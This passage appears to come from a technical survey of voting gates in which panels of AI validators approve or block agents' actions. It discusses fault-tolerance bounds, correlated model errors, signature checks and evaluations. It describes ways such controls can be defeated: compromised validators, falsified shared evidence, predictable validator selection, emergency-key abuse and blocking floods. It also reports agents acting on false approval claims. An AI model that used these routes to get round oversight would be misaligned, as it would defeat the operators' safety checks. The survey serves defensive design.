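A badly chosen approval rule can fail even with 3f + 1 validators. Xu and Ounis found such a fault in their own protocol. In their example, eight honest agents judge a claim, and five find the evidence insufficient while three find that it supports the claim. Two Byzantine agents also vote "support", which produces a five-to-five tie. The published tie-break favoured "support", and five signatures were enough for a valid certificate, so the protocol certified the view of the honest minority. They now require a lead of at least one vote, which reduced the share of rounds that reached a decision by at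 most two percentage points. With the same votes, a gate would approve an action under a 5-of-10 rule, which has no tie-break, but not under a 6-of-10 rule.

### Model errors and crashes

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for using 2f + 1 members. Its system divides a task into small steps, sends each step to several models and takes the most common answer. The paper argues that a model's errors are like crashes, because the model is wrong but not hostile, and that 2f + 1 members are enough to tolerate f crashes.

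A crashed validator casts no vote, whereas a mistaken one can sign an approval for an unsafe action. If validators could only crash, every vote that arrived would be correct. A trusted gate could then act on a single approval, and f + 1 validators would be enough to tolerate f crashes. Protocols such as Paxos and Raft, which Patel and colleagues cite, need 2f + 1 machines because they have no single trusted vote counter. Any two majorities must therefore overlap for one decision to carry over to the next.

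The number 2f + 1 can still be right for a gate. The earlier derivation assumed only that at most f validators vote wrongly, for any reason, and that a trusted component counts the votes. The bound also holds for Patel and colleagues' system because it tallies the answers centrally, not because errors resemble crashes.

The argument lacks a limit on f. An attacker may have only two keys, but three honest models can still be wrong at once. Patel and colleagues calculate that a majority of five models, each wrong 5 per cent of the time, would be wrong 0.11 per cent of the time, assuming that their errors are independent. They also assume that when models err, they rarely choose the same wrong answer. That assumption does not hold for a gate whose validators only approve or reject, because every mistaken vote on an unsafe action is an approval.

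*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) instead counts both mistaken and hostile agents as Byzantine, because the other agents cannot tell them apart. This adds no requirements for a gate with a trusted counter, since a wrong approval has the same effect whatever caused it. When several machines must agree without a trusted counter, it overstates the danger, because a mistaken validator does not sign two conflicting approvals and so cannot split the group as a hostile one can.

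### The Honest Quorum Problem

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) treats mistaken validators separately from hostile ones. It defines an honest validator as one that follows the voting protocol, meaning it signs once, answers on time and judges the correct evidence. The problem is that enough honest validators can still approve an unsafe action and produce a valid proof.

No rule based only on counting votes can guarantee a correct decision. Suppose every validator approves deleting a directory, which might hold duplicates or the last restore points. If the signed votes are identical in both cases, the gate must make the same decision in both, and it will be wrong in one of them. A guarantee therefore needs something more, such as a program that can test for safety, trustworthy independent evidence, or a limit on how many honest validators approve the same unsafe action.

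He and Yu develop the last option with two numbers. The first, e, is the largest number of honest validators expected to approve the same unsafe action. The second, u, is the largest number expected to provide no usable approval for a safe action, because they reject it, abstain, time out or return an unreadable answer. Neither number includes the f Byzantine validators. In the notation used here, the conditions are:

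```
safety:      n > f + e
liveness:    n ≤ m − f − u
agreement:   2n − m > f
```

Safety means that no unsafe action can collect n approvals. Liveness means that a safe action can collect them, provided messages eventually arrive. Agreement means that two conflicting actions cannot both collect n approvals, and it requires that only Byzantine validators sign conflicting votes. Agreement matters only when conflicting approvals could both take effect, so a gate that handles one action at a time does not need it.

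He and Yu illustrate the conditions with invented figures for two panels of seven validators. One panel mixes three model families, and the other consists of seven copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes.

| | Mixed panel | Seven copies |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine validators (f) | 1 | 1 |
| Honest validators that wrongly approve (e) | 2 | 5 |
| Honest validators with no usable approval (u) | 1 | 2 |
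| Safety requires | n ≥ 4 | n ≥ 7 |
| Agreement requires | n ≥ 5 | n ≥ 5 |
| Liveness requires | n ≤ 5 | n ≤ 4 |
| Rules that meet all three | 5-of-7 | none |

With a single trusted gate, the mixed panel could also use 4-of-7. Even with that gate, no rule works for the seven copies, because safety requires all seven approvals and only four are sure to be available.

Without the agreement condition, the panel needs at least 2f + e + u + 1 validators. If no honest validator errs or fails to answer, this is the familiar 2f + 1, and adding the agreement condition gives 3f + 1. Without that condition, a panel of five can tolerate two compromised validators only if the other three are always right and always answer. If one validator is compromised, at most two others can be mistaken or silent.

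Treating every mistaken validator as Byzantine would be simpler, but with f = 1 and e = 2 it would require 3 × (1 + 2) + 1 = 10 validators. The separate conditions allow the mixed panel to work with seven.

The limits e and u are statistical. In the example, He and Yu allow each to be exceeded 5 per cent of the time, so more than two honest validators might approve up to one unsafe action in 20. Even if the panel had stayed within its limit on all 30 unsafe cases in the calibration set for He and Yu's prototype, the true failure rate could have been nearly 10 per cent. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 unsafe cases without a failure. An attacker can also search for the kinds of action on which the panel does worst, and an average over ordinary cases does not measure how often the panel fails on those.

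### The smallest coalition that can authorise an action

The safety bound can also be expressed as the number of validators an attacker must take over. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, call this number the authority cut. It is the size of the smallest group whose signatures satisfy the approval rule, so it is one for a single signer and two for a 2-of-3 rule. If all votes count equally, it equals n, but if votes are weighted, it falls to one when a single validator has enough weight to pass an action alone.

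The figure holds only if each signer controls a separate key that nobody else can forge or share, and honest signers do not endorse false claims. If one administrator's account controls two of the three keys, an attacker who takes over that account can satisfy a 2-of-3 rule.

Zhu and colleagues tested agents on simulated tasks such as paying a $100 expense claim. The agent was told that the expense had been approved, but could not see whether this was true. In 240 trials per model, the approval was false and the proof of authorisation was invalid. Agents requested the payment or other protected action in 52.1 per cent of these trials with Nemotron 3 Super, 54.2 per cent with Llama 4 Maverick, 0.8 per cent with GPT-5.4 and none with Claude Sonnet 5. The tool checked each proof before acting and carried out none of the requests. Its code guaranteed this result by rejecting every invalid proof,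 but the result shows how much such a check can matter when the agent is easily misled.

A valid proof of a false claim had the opposite result. In a separate test with Llama, Zhu and colleagues varied the number of compromised signers. No false claim led to an action until the compromised signers reached the authority cut, at which point every false claim did. The tool verified who had signed, but not whether the expense had been approved. The researchers chose Llama for this test partly because it had behaved as expected in a pilot, so its 100 per cent rate may not apply to other models.

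An approval rule can also be safe but of little use if the agent does not act on its approvals. Under a 2-of-3 rule, Claude Sonnet 5 acted on only 0.8 per cent of true claims. This figure measures how often the agent acted, not how often any validator was wrong. When the claim was false and two signers were compromised, the model requested the action in 3.3 per cent of trials under the 2-of-3 rule, compared with 40 per cent under a single-signer rule. The 2-of-3 rule does not always have this effect, since Llama completed every task with a true claim under all three rules in a separate test.

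### Tests of n-of-m signatures

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) tested whether software counts signatures correctly. The signers represented people who decide whether a halted agent may resume, not models that judge its actions. Each signed the same record of the evidence and the decision. The verifier required a set number of valid signatures from different registered people.

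Fernandez ran 1,000 events in each of seven scenarios. In three, enough people had signed, and the verifier accepted every event. In two others, one signature was missing, and the verifier rejected every event. In the last two, a simulated attacker with one genuine key forged a second person's signature in one scenario and submitted the same person's signature twice in the other. The verifier accepted none of these 2,000 attempts.

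Other tests covered faults that a gate would also face:

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Clock error, with a limit of 300 seconds | Accepted records 299 seconds out and rejected those 301 seconds out |
| Wrong public key on file for a genuine signer | Rejected all 1,000 records |
| Same record submitted 1,000 times, with only a time limit | Accepted all 1,000 |
| Same record submitted 1,000 times, with a list of used identifiers | Accepted one |

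The wrong public key caused no false acceptances, but it blocked a legitimate signer. An attacker who can edit the list of keys can therefore silence validators without stealing anything from them.

These tests show that the code works as designed, but they provide little evidence about the quality of decisions. Fernandez notes that a person with a valid key can sign a malicious decision and the verifier will accept it. The seven scenarios also left out a case that matters for availability, in which enough valid signatures arrive with a forged one. A gate should ignore the forgery and count the rest. If it rejected the whole bundle, anyone able to add a bad signature could block any action.

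### Missing, late and malformed votes

A plain n-of-m gate fails closed when votes are missing as long as n stays fixed, because a missing vote doesn't count as an approval. The gate should treat late and malformed votes as missing. The system in He and Yu's *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* rejects or escalates an action if there are too few votes, a required kind of validator is absent or a validator's output is malformed.

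Small coding errors can undo this tolerance. The first version of the software in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* counted warnings as approvals, which made four voting rules behave identically. The developers noticed the error only because their simulation showed no difference between the rules.

Vetoes make missing votes harder to handle. If the software that collects the votes is compromised, it could pass on the approvals and drop the recovery validator's veto. He and Yu's *Semantic Quorum Assurance* prevents this by requiring the gate to have a valid signed record from every validator on the panel. Read literally, however, this rule lets one silent validator block an action that the other six approve. The gate could instead require a record from each validator with a veto and only n approvals overall.

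The gate also needs a deadline. Jo and Park recommend a generous one, because models differ in speed. A short deadline makes slow but honest validators count as silent, which raises u. With a long deadline, a hostile validator can delay each action by waiting until the last moment. A gate without vetoes can avoid most of this delay by acting as soon as it has n approvals.

When a gate refuses an action for lack of votes, its message should include that reason so that the agent can try again later. He and Yu treat such a result as no verdict, not as evidence that the action is unsafe. Xu and Ounis's protocol attaches a reason from a fixed list to every round that ends without a decision.

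Failing closed turns some hidden failures into visible delays. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* models a step where the agent makes a defect 10 per cent of the time and all three validators must approve. Each validator misses 20 per cent of defects, and some of the misses are shared. The agent tries to repair the defects they catch, but a tenth of the repairs fail. On these assumed figures, 0.66 per cent of steps would let a defect through unnoticed, and 0.93 per cent would stop and wait for a person.

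### Blocking as an attack

An attacker needs m − n + 1 validators to block every action, or just one if it has a veto. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* simulated a panel in which every validator had a veto, and a single validator that always objected stopped all good work under all four voting rules. If a panel has to reach agreement, one hostile member can prevent it even without a veto, as happened in experiments by Berdoz and colleagues.

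Refusing an action can cause harm. If the backup volume is filling up, blocking every legitimate clean-up will eventually stop new backups. An attacker who has stolen credentials would gain time by blocking the change that revokes them.

Blocking can also lead to unsafe approvals. If the gate sends blocked actions to a person, one hostile validator that rejects everything creates a long queue of harmless requests. The attacker can then add a harmful one and hope that a tired reviewer approves it.

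*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* uses a severity cap to limit unproven validators, which can issue warnings but cannot block work by themselves. It also limits how many times the agent can try to fix a problem before the software stops and asks a person. An operator can test established validators by regularly submitting actions known to be safe. A validator that rejects all of them is either broken or compromised, and the operator can remove it.

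### Replacing validators

The number of compromised validators can grow. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how an attack can spread from one agent to another or arrive through a component that many agents share. A panel designed for f = 1 may therefore become unsafe within months, so operators need a way to remove a validator and revoke its key.

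In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, the selection procedure skips validators with revoked keys. Fernandez's verifier still accepts records signed before a person's key was revoked. That makes sense for an archive, but a gate should check the key again just before execution, because a thief may have signed with it before anyone noticed the theft.

An attacker can also target the procedure that selects validators. He and Yu's procedure chooses validators by weight and diversity and breaks ties with a value computed from the proposal and the state version. An agent that can predict the result could vary a harmless detail of its proposal until the tie-break favours a validator it has compromised. Adding a random value to the computation, fixed by the gate only after the agent submits the proposal, would prevent this.

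Replacing a validator can also change e and u, even if the new one is better, because the panel's shared mistakes may change. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu) suggests that a panel's test results should expire after about 30 days, or immediately if a provider updates a model. Until new tests are complete, the gate would ask a person or require m − f approvals, which is six for the panel of seven. If the Byzantine validator withholds its vote and one honest validator fails to answer, only five approvals remain, so requiring six could block much of the safe work.

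### Emergency override

A gate that fails closed will sometimes block an urgent repair. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), authorised people can sign an emergency request, for example during a network outage. The software checks their signatures against separate administrative keys, which agents cannot access, and a separate emergency policy. It also raises an alert and keeps a permanent record. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu) relaxes the voting requirements in an emergency but still requires evidence, narrow permissions and a review afterwards.

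An emergency override gives an attacker another route. Even if the ordinary route needs five approvals, an attacker who compromises one operator able to sign emergency requests can authorize any action the emergency policy allows. The system's authority cut for those actions is therefore one. Requiring two operators raises it to two, but the second may be unavailable in an emergency. A narrow emergency policy helps more, because it could let one operator add storage or restart a service but still require the full panel to approve deleting restore points.

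One person can safely hold the power to freeze all changes for a short time, because a freeze cannot force an action through. Lifting the freeze should require more people, as in Fernandez's scheme for restarting a halted agent.

Blockchain designers face a similar problem, because an attack can unfold in minutes while a vote of members takes much longer. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a research plan for one such network, includes research questions on how to limit an emergency committee's powers in scope and time, how to revoke them, and how members should review its actions afterwards. Another is how much the committee's existence reduces trust even if it never acts. For a gate, part of that loss comes from the emergency keys, which are worth stealing at any time, not just during an emergency.

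## When validators fail together

The error rates worked out earlier for n-of-m rules assumed that validators err independently. That assumption fails when validators share a misconception or read the same false report.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

N-version programming depends on the same assumption. Knight and Leveson tested it statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with a reference program's.

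Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

The shared faults appeared at both universities, so the students had not copied a local habit. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are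 difficult for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove individual slips but leave common misconceptions.

The programs were short, and most of the students had less than a year's experience outside their courses. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The study combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected from independent failures. The most common shared mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle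 that contains them. Changing the language did not prevent it. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had some failures, and in 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. However, more than half of all the single-program failures came from one very poor program, which two others could easily outvote. Voting did much less against the shared mistake. Trios that failed on any input failed on about 416 on average, and the worst failed on 419. The same pattern should apply to a gate, where voting corrects an error made by one validator but lets through an error shared by most of them.

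### Effective votes

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how far language models share mistakes. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. This task, known as natural language inference, is very different from approving an agent's actions, but it has a thorough answer key because 100 people had labelled each pair. Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

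The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8 per cent. If the members' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right on about 94 per cent. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although nobody could have identified that member without the answer key. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's score by 1.3 points.

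Agreement among the models was also weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and that verdict was wrong on 9.1 per cent of them. If the models' errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where independence predicts fewer than one.

Kohli summarised the overlap with a formula from survey sampling. It uses φ, the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For a panel of m models (Kohli writes k for m):

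```
effective votes = m / (1 + (m − 1) × φ)
                = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)
                = 2.18
```

As m grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. Five of these models provide 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four add only 0.22.

Some of the shared errors may not be errors. Of the 51 pairs that every model got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. In 22 of them, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label. But ambiguity explains only part of the overlap, because the nine models still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. The models are older than the best of late 2026. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but that alone would not make their remaining mistakes independent.

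### A model of shared errors

To see what shared errors do to a gate, suppose that with probability c all the validators give one common verdict, perhaps because they all misread the proposal in the same way. The rest of the time, they vote independently. In either case, each validator approves an unsafe action with probability p. Then

```
wrongful approval = c × p + (1 − c) × (rate for independent validators)
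```

With p = 0.1 and c = 0.4, a 3-of-3 rule approves an unsafe action with probability 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0406. That is 4.06 per cent of unsafe actions, about 40 times the 0.1 per cent it would approve if the validators failed independently. The next table shows the same calculation for other rules and for safe actions, which each validator rejects with probability 0.1.

| Rule | Unsafe approved, independent | Unsafe approved, c = 0.4 | Safe blocked, independent | Safe blocked, c = 0.4 |
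|---|---|---|---|---|
| One validator | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 5.7% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 4.06% | 27.1% | 20.3% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.046% | 4.03% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 4.001% | 41.0% | 28.6% |

The first term of the formula, c × p, contains neither n nor m, so no number of validators can bring wrongful approvals below 4 per cent. Moving from 3-of-3 to 5-of-5 lowers wrongful approvals by only 0.06 percentage points and blocks another 8 per cent of safe actions.

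In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu prove a more general version. If a hidden cause makes every copy of a model approve the same unsafe action, and there are enough copies to satisfy the approval rule, the gate fails at least as often as that cause occurs. Adding copies does not make the cause rarer.

In the earlier example of 10,000 proposed actions, 100 of them unsafe, the 4-of-5 rule had a total cost of 1,266. With c at 0.4, it lets through about four unsafe actions, and the cost rises to roughly 41,000. It still has the lowest cost of any five-validator rule, and it is much better than a single validator, which would let through ten. But changing n can no longer reduce the cost much. To lower the floor to one in 1,000 unsafe actions, the operator would have to cut c from 40 to 1 per cent, or p from 10 to 0.25 per cent.

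### Why correlation is not enough

Although c equals the correlation between any two validators' errors in this model, Kohli's panel shows that using a measured φ as c would be a mistake. The panel's members were wrong 32.5 per cent of the time on average. With c at 0.391, the model predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 12.7 per cent of the pairs and the majority on at most 21 per cent. In fact, all nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent and the majority on 28 per cent. Members often erred together in groups large enough to win the vote but smaller than the full panel.

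He and Yu make the general point that the correlation between pairs does not determine how often a whole quorum goes wrong. For example, take three validators that each approve 10 per cent of unsafe actions, with a correlation of 0.4 between any two. By the formula, they provide 1.67 effective votes. Two very different panels fit that description:

| How the mistakes overlap | 2-of-3 approves | 3-of-3 approves |
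|---|---|---|
| Two validators often err together, but never all three | 13.8% | 0% |
| Whenever two err, the third does too | 4.6% | 4.6% |

On the first panel, the 2-of-3 rule is worse than a single validator. The effective vote count is the same for both panels, so the operator cannot use it to detect this problem.

The operator therefore has to measure joint failures directly, by submitting unsafe test actions and counting how often at least n validators approve one. The bounds that allow for mistaken validators also depend on this measurement, but very rare failures would take too many tests to observe. Butler and Finelli reached that conclusion about software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates such software needs.

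### When the evidence is wrong

Validators can also fail together even when their reasoning is sound. Suppose a backup catalogue lists a second set of restore points, but someone deleted that set an hour ago. Any validator that relies on the catalogue will conclude that the first set is safe to delete, even if it uses a better model.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) defines an "epistemic fault domain" as the group of validators that a single fault can affect. The "structural epistemic cut" is the smallest number of separate faults that could together affect enough validators to approve an action. Each validator's own possible misjudgement also counts as a fault, but it affects only that validator.

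In the main example, a gate requires approval from three of five validators, and three of the five depend on the same stale monitoring data. One fault in that data can therefore produce all the approvals the gate requires, so the cut is 1. The table applies the same idea to the stale catalogue, assuming that every other validator has its own source.

| Gate | Validators that read the catalogue | Cut |
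|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3-of-7, after adding two validators | 3 | 1 |
| 4-of-5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5-of-7 | 3 | 3 |
| 3-of-5, after giving two of the readers other sources | 1 | 3 |

Adding two validators leaves the cut at 1 because the original three still read the catalogue, and their three approvals are still enough, whatever the new validators decide. He and Yu prove this in general. As long as n stays the same, every group that could approve an action before can still do so, and the same faults still reach that group. New validators can also lower the cut if they share sources with the old ones. To raise it, the operator has to increase n or change what the validators read. Increasing n also blocks more safe actions.

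The authority cut measures a different weakness. An attacker needs three signing keys to forge an approval under a 3-of-5 rule. But an attacker who can falsify the catalogue can get an approval without any keys, because three honest validators will sign it themselves.

A fault that reaches a validator doesn't always mislead it, so the cut is a cautious estimate. If the cut is 3, one or two faults cannot get an unsafe action approved, as long as the list of possible faults is complete and the operator knows everything each validator relies on. The second condition is hard to meet. He and Yu describe two validators that query different services and must both approve, which suggests a cut of 2, but if both services read from one database, the cut is 1. Discovering a shared source never raises the cut, so He and Yu recommend treating unknown sources as shared.

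The cut also doesn't measure how likely a gate is to fail. A gate that depends on one source that fails once in ten years may be safer than a gate that depends on two sources that fail every week.

He and Yu propose that the gate check the cut after the vote, using logs of what each validator read. If the cut is too low, the gate blocks the action and the control software must assemble a different panel for a new vote. False log entries could make the validators' shared sources look separate.

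### The simulation

In a simulation, He and Yu compared shared and separate evidence. Each run in the table below contained one fault and an unsafe action. The fault reached all three validators when they shared evidence, but only one when their evidence was separate.

| Panel | Evidence | Unsafe actions approved, 2-of-3 | Unsafe actions approved, 3-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, three times | Shared | 97.3% | 74.4% |
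| Three different models | Shared | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model, three times | Separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Three different models | Separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |

Giving validators separate evidence made a great difference in the simulation, but using different models made almost none. The simulation's "models" were not language models but labels in a program that made each validator approve with a preset probability. For a false monitoring reading, that probability was 94 per cent if the fault reached the validator. The simulation also left out faults that affect every copy of a model, which are the main weakness of a panel that uses only one model. The figures therefore confirm that the program follows He and Yu's assumptions, but they do not measure how often real models believe false evidence or how much a mixture of models would help.

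Under the same assumptions, a larger panel can let through more unsafe actions. If each validator that reads the false data approves 94 per cent of unsafe actions, a 2-of-3 panel lets through 98.96 per cent and a 4-of-7 panel 99.96 per cent. The rate rises because a majority vote amplifies whatever most validators tend to do, which here is to approve actions they should reject.

He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks for a test with real models but report no results from them. In one task, an agent proposes to delete a copy of an orders database. A monitoring service incorrectly shows no active queries when there are three. Records of network traffic and the database's own status show that clients are connected. If three validators each read and trust a different source, two will reject the deletion.

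### Different models

The easiest way to diversify a panel is to use models from several companies, but Kohli's results suggest that this helps only a little. Errors by two models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. Each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the remaining seven provided 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the original nine did. Rewording the prompt had almost no effect, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

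An operator can do better by choosing models with low measured overlap instead of choosing them by maker. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.16, so together they provide 1.72 effective votes, slightly more than three models from the panel provide on average. But overlap on sentence pairs may not predict overlap on agents' actions, so the operator would have to measure it on the kinds of unsafe actions the gate will receive.

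Using different models also protects against faults specific to one model or provider, such as an outage, a bad update or planted text that misleads only that model. It does not protect against false evidence, which can mislead all of them.

### Different methods

A gate can also combine models with a different kind of check. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) tried this with a panel of seven models that read 3,241 programs and judged whether each was correct, meaning that it passed all the tests for its problem. Shu replaced one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of those tests.

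The panel's effective votes fell only slightly, from 2.61 to 2.57, but its accuracy rose from 82.4 to 84.3 per cent. The whole gain came from the 16 per cent of cases where the models had split four to three, because replacing one vote cannot reverse a wider margin. Of the panel's 569 errors, 370 had a wider margin. When Shu let the test result overturn any four-to-three vote, accuracy rose to 85.6 per cent. The partial test alone scored 87.6 per cent and the best single model scored 87.2 per cent, both higher than any version of the panel.

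The test used a different method from the models, but its mistakes correlated with theirs about as strongly as the models' mistakes did with one another. It was also less accurate, at 81.7 per cent, on the programs the panel had disagreed on.

The gain in accuracy is misleading for a gate. A correct program passes every test, so the partial test, which uses a fifth of them, never rejects one, and all its mistakes are wrongful approvals. Shu's figures imply that it approved about 63 per cent of the faulty programs, compared with about 42 per cent for the panel. Letting the test overturn close votes cut wrongful rejections from about 12 to 6 per cent but raised wrongful approvals to about 47 per cent, which is a bad trade when a wrongful approval can destroy a database.

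The same test would be more useful as a separate condition, so that a program must both pass it and get the panel's approval. The test could then stop some faulty programs, including any that all seven models had wrongly approved, without blocking any correct ones. In the shared-error model, a separate check that misses a fraction q of unsafe actions lowers the floor from c × p to c × p × q, if it does not tend to miss the same actions as the models. If c × p is 4 per cent and the check misses one unsafe action in ten, the floor falls to 0.4 per cent.

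A policy rule that counts the remaining restore points could serve as this check for the backup deletion. But if it took its count from the stale catalogue, it would fail along with the models.

### Separate evidence in one package

He and Yu's *Semantic Quorum Assurance* and *The Honest Quorum Problem* require all votes to refer to the same evidence, so that votes based on different facts can't be combined. Giving validators separate evidence conflicts with this requirement. But when all the validators read one package, a single false entry can reach all of them, and the cut is 1 for any n and m.

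One way round this is to tie the votes to a list of evidence packages instead of a single package. The control software collects reports from several sources, hashes each one and puts the hashes in a list. Every validator signs the hash of the whole list and also records which report it read. For the deletion of the first set of restore points, the result might look like this:

```
evidence list:   A  backup catalogue      (shows a second set)
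                 B  storage listing       (shows an empty volume)
                 C  latest restore test   (failed: no files found)

recovery-1:      signed the list, read A, approve
recovery-2:      signed the list, read B, reject
recovery-3:      signed the list, read C, reject
```

All three votes refer to the same list, so nobody can move a vote to a different set of facts. But each validator relies on a different source, and a 2-of-3 rule blocks the deletion. He and Yu's vote format in *The Honest Quorum Problem* already includes the identity of the common package, the hash of the evidence each validator actually used, and a record of where its assessment came from. With this information, the gate could also require that the approvals rest on at least two different reports.

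The sources still have to be actually separate. The catalogue and the storage listing may both come from one database. The control software handles all three reports, so if an attacker compromises it, a single fault again affects all the validators. If each source signed its own report, the control software could not alter it but could still leave it out.

Each report also has to contain enough information for a decision. He and Yu made sure that any one accurate report was sufficient in the 120 tasks, but real evidence is often spread across several places. If only the restore test reveals the danger, the validator that reads it will be outvoted in a 2-of-3 vote. The gate would need to give that validator a veto or hold a second round in which all the validators see the fact behind the objection.

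An ordinary program can catch some of these conflicts before any model votes. It would compare the number of restore points in each report and stop the action if the numbers differed. Reports from slightly different moments sometimes disagree for harmless reasons, so the control software should fetch them again before stopping anything. If the catalogue still shows a second set and the storage listing still shows an empty volume, the gate should refuse the deletion until someone finds out which is right.

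## What tests of complete gates have found

Most experiments described so far tested one part of a gate, such as a rule compiler, a signature check or a panel of judges. The fullest test of a whole voting gate is He and Yu's June 2026 evaluation of their Semantic Quorum Assurance prototype. Large companies also use gates daily, but these combine fixed checks with a single model reviewer instead of a vote.

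### The 500 scenarios

Researchers He and Yu generated 500 proposed infrastructure changes from templates: 180 for Kubernetes, 160 for databases and 160 for access rights and network security. Each scenario had a snapshot of the system, the proposed action and a summary of the agent's evidence. The set had 310 changes labelled safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. A program assigned the labels by testing whether each change would break a stated condition, and the two researchers then checked them. The unsafe changes included deleting the only usable backup and opening an administrative port to the whole internet. The researchers based 96 of them on public incidents but invented the names, logs and configurations.

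The study used 100 scenarios to set the validators' weights, the confidence corrections and the risk thresholds. The main results excluded 30 ambiguous scenarios from the other 400, leaving 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes. The study ran every scenario with five random seeds because a model can answer the same question differently each time. This gave 1,250 trials with safe changes and 600 with unsafe ones.

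The full gate used four models: two frontier models from different companies, a compact model and a locally hosted coding model. The paper does not name them. The table compares the full gate with three simpler checks.

| Check | What decides | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static policy | Hand-written rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-review | The proposing model, after listing what could go wrong | 18.5% | 8.7% |
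| Same-model panel | Copies of the compact model, as many as the full gate would use | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full gate | Mixed models with specialised roles, weights and vetoes | 0.3% | 3.1% |

In absolute numbers, the full gate approved about two of the 600 unsafe trials and rejected about 39 of the 1,250 safe ones.

### What each part contributed

He and Yu then changed one part of the gate at a time and repeated the test. They call these results preliminary.

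| Version of the gate | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| No confidence weighting | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| No vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| No diversity requirement | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |
| Compact model only | 21.0% | 6.8% |

The specialised roles made a very large difference. With generic roles, the gate approved nearly as many unsafe changes as self-review did and rejected more safe ones. Generic roles probably also weakened the vetoes, because vetoes belong to particular roles.

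The last row has the same figures as the same-model panel in the first table. Every validator in that panel was a copy of the compact model, so its results don't separate the effect of using identical models from the effect of using a compact one. A panel of identical frontier models might have done much better. The gap between self-review and the same-model panel doesn't isolate the effect of extra votes either, because self-review used the proposing agent's model, which the paper does not identify.

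He and Yu do not report a test of one strong model given all six role descriptions and all the system data that the panel's members read between them. Such a test would have helped to separate the value of voting from the value of good instructions. They also do not say how much of the system data the self-reviewing model received.

A stress test also examined how the gate would perform if its validators' mistakes were more closely linked. Instead of making new model calls, it resampled the recorded votes with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method for generating random outcomes with a chosen degree of correlation.

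| Correlation between validators' mistakes | Unsafe approved, same-model panel | Unsafe approved, full gate | Safe rejected, full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 0.25 | 8.7% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 13.6% | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.75 | 18.8% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 21.0% | 8.4% | 4.1% |

The 0.3 per cent from the main test falls between the first two rows, as expected if the mixed validators' mistakes were only weakly correlated. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between models from different families, although on a very different task. The same-model panel's 21.0 per cent matches the bottom row, where extra copies add nothing.

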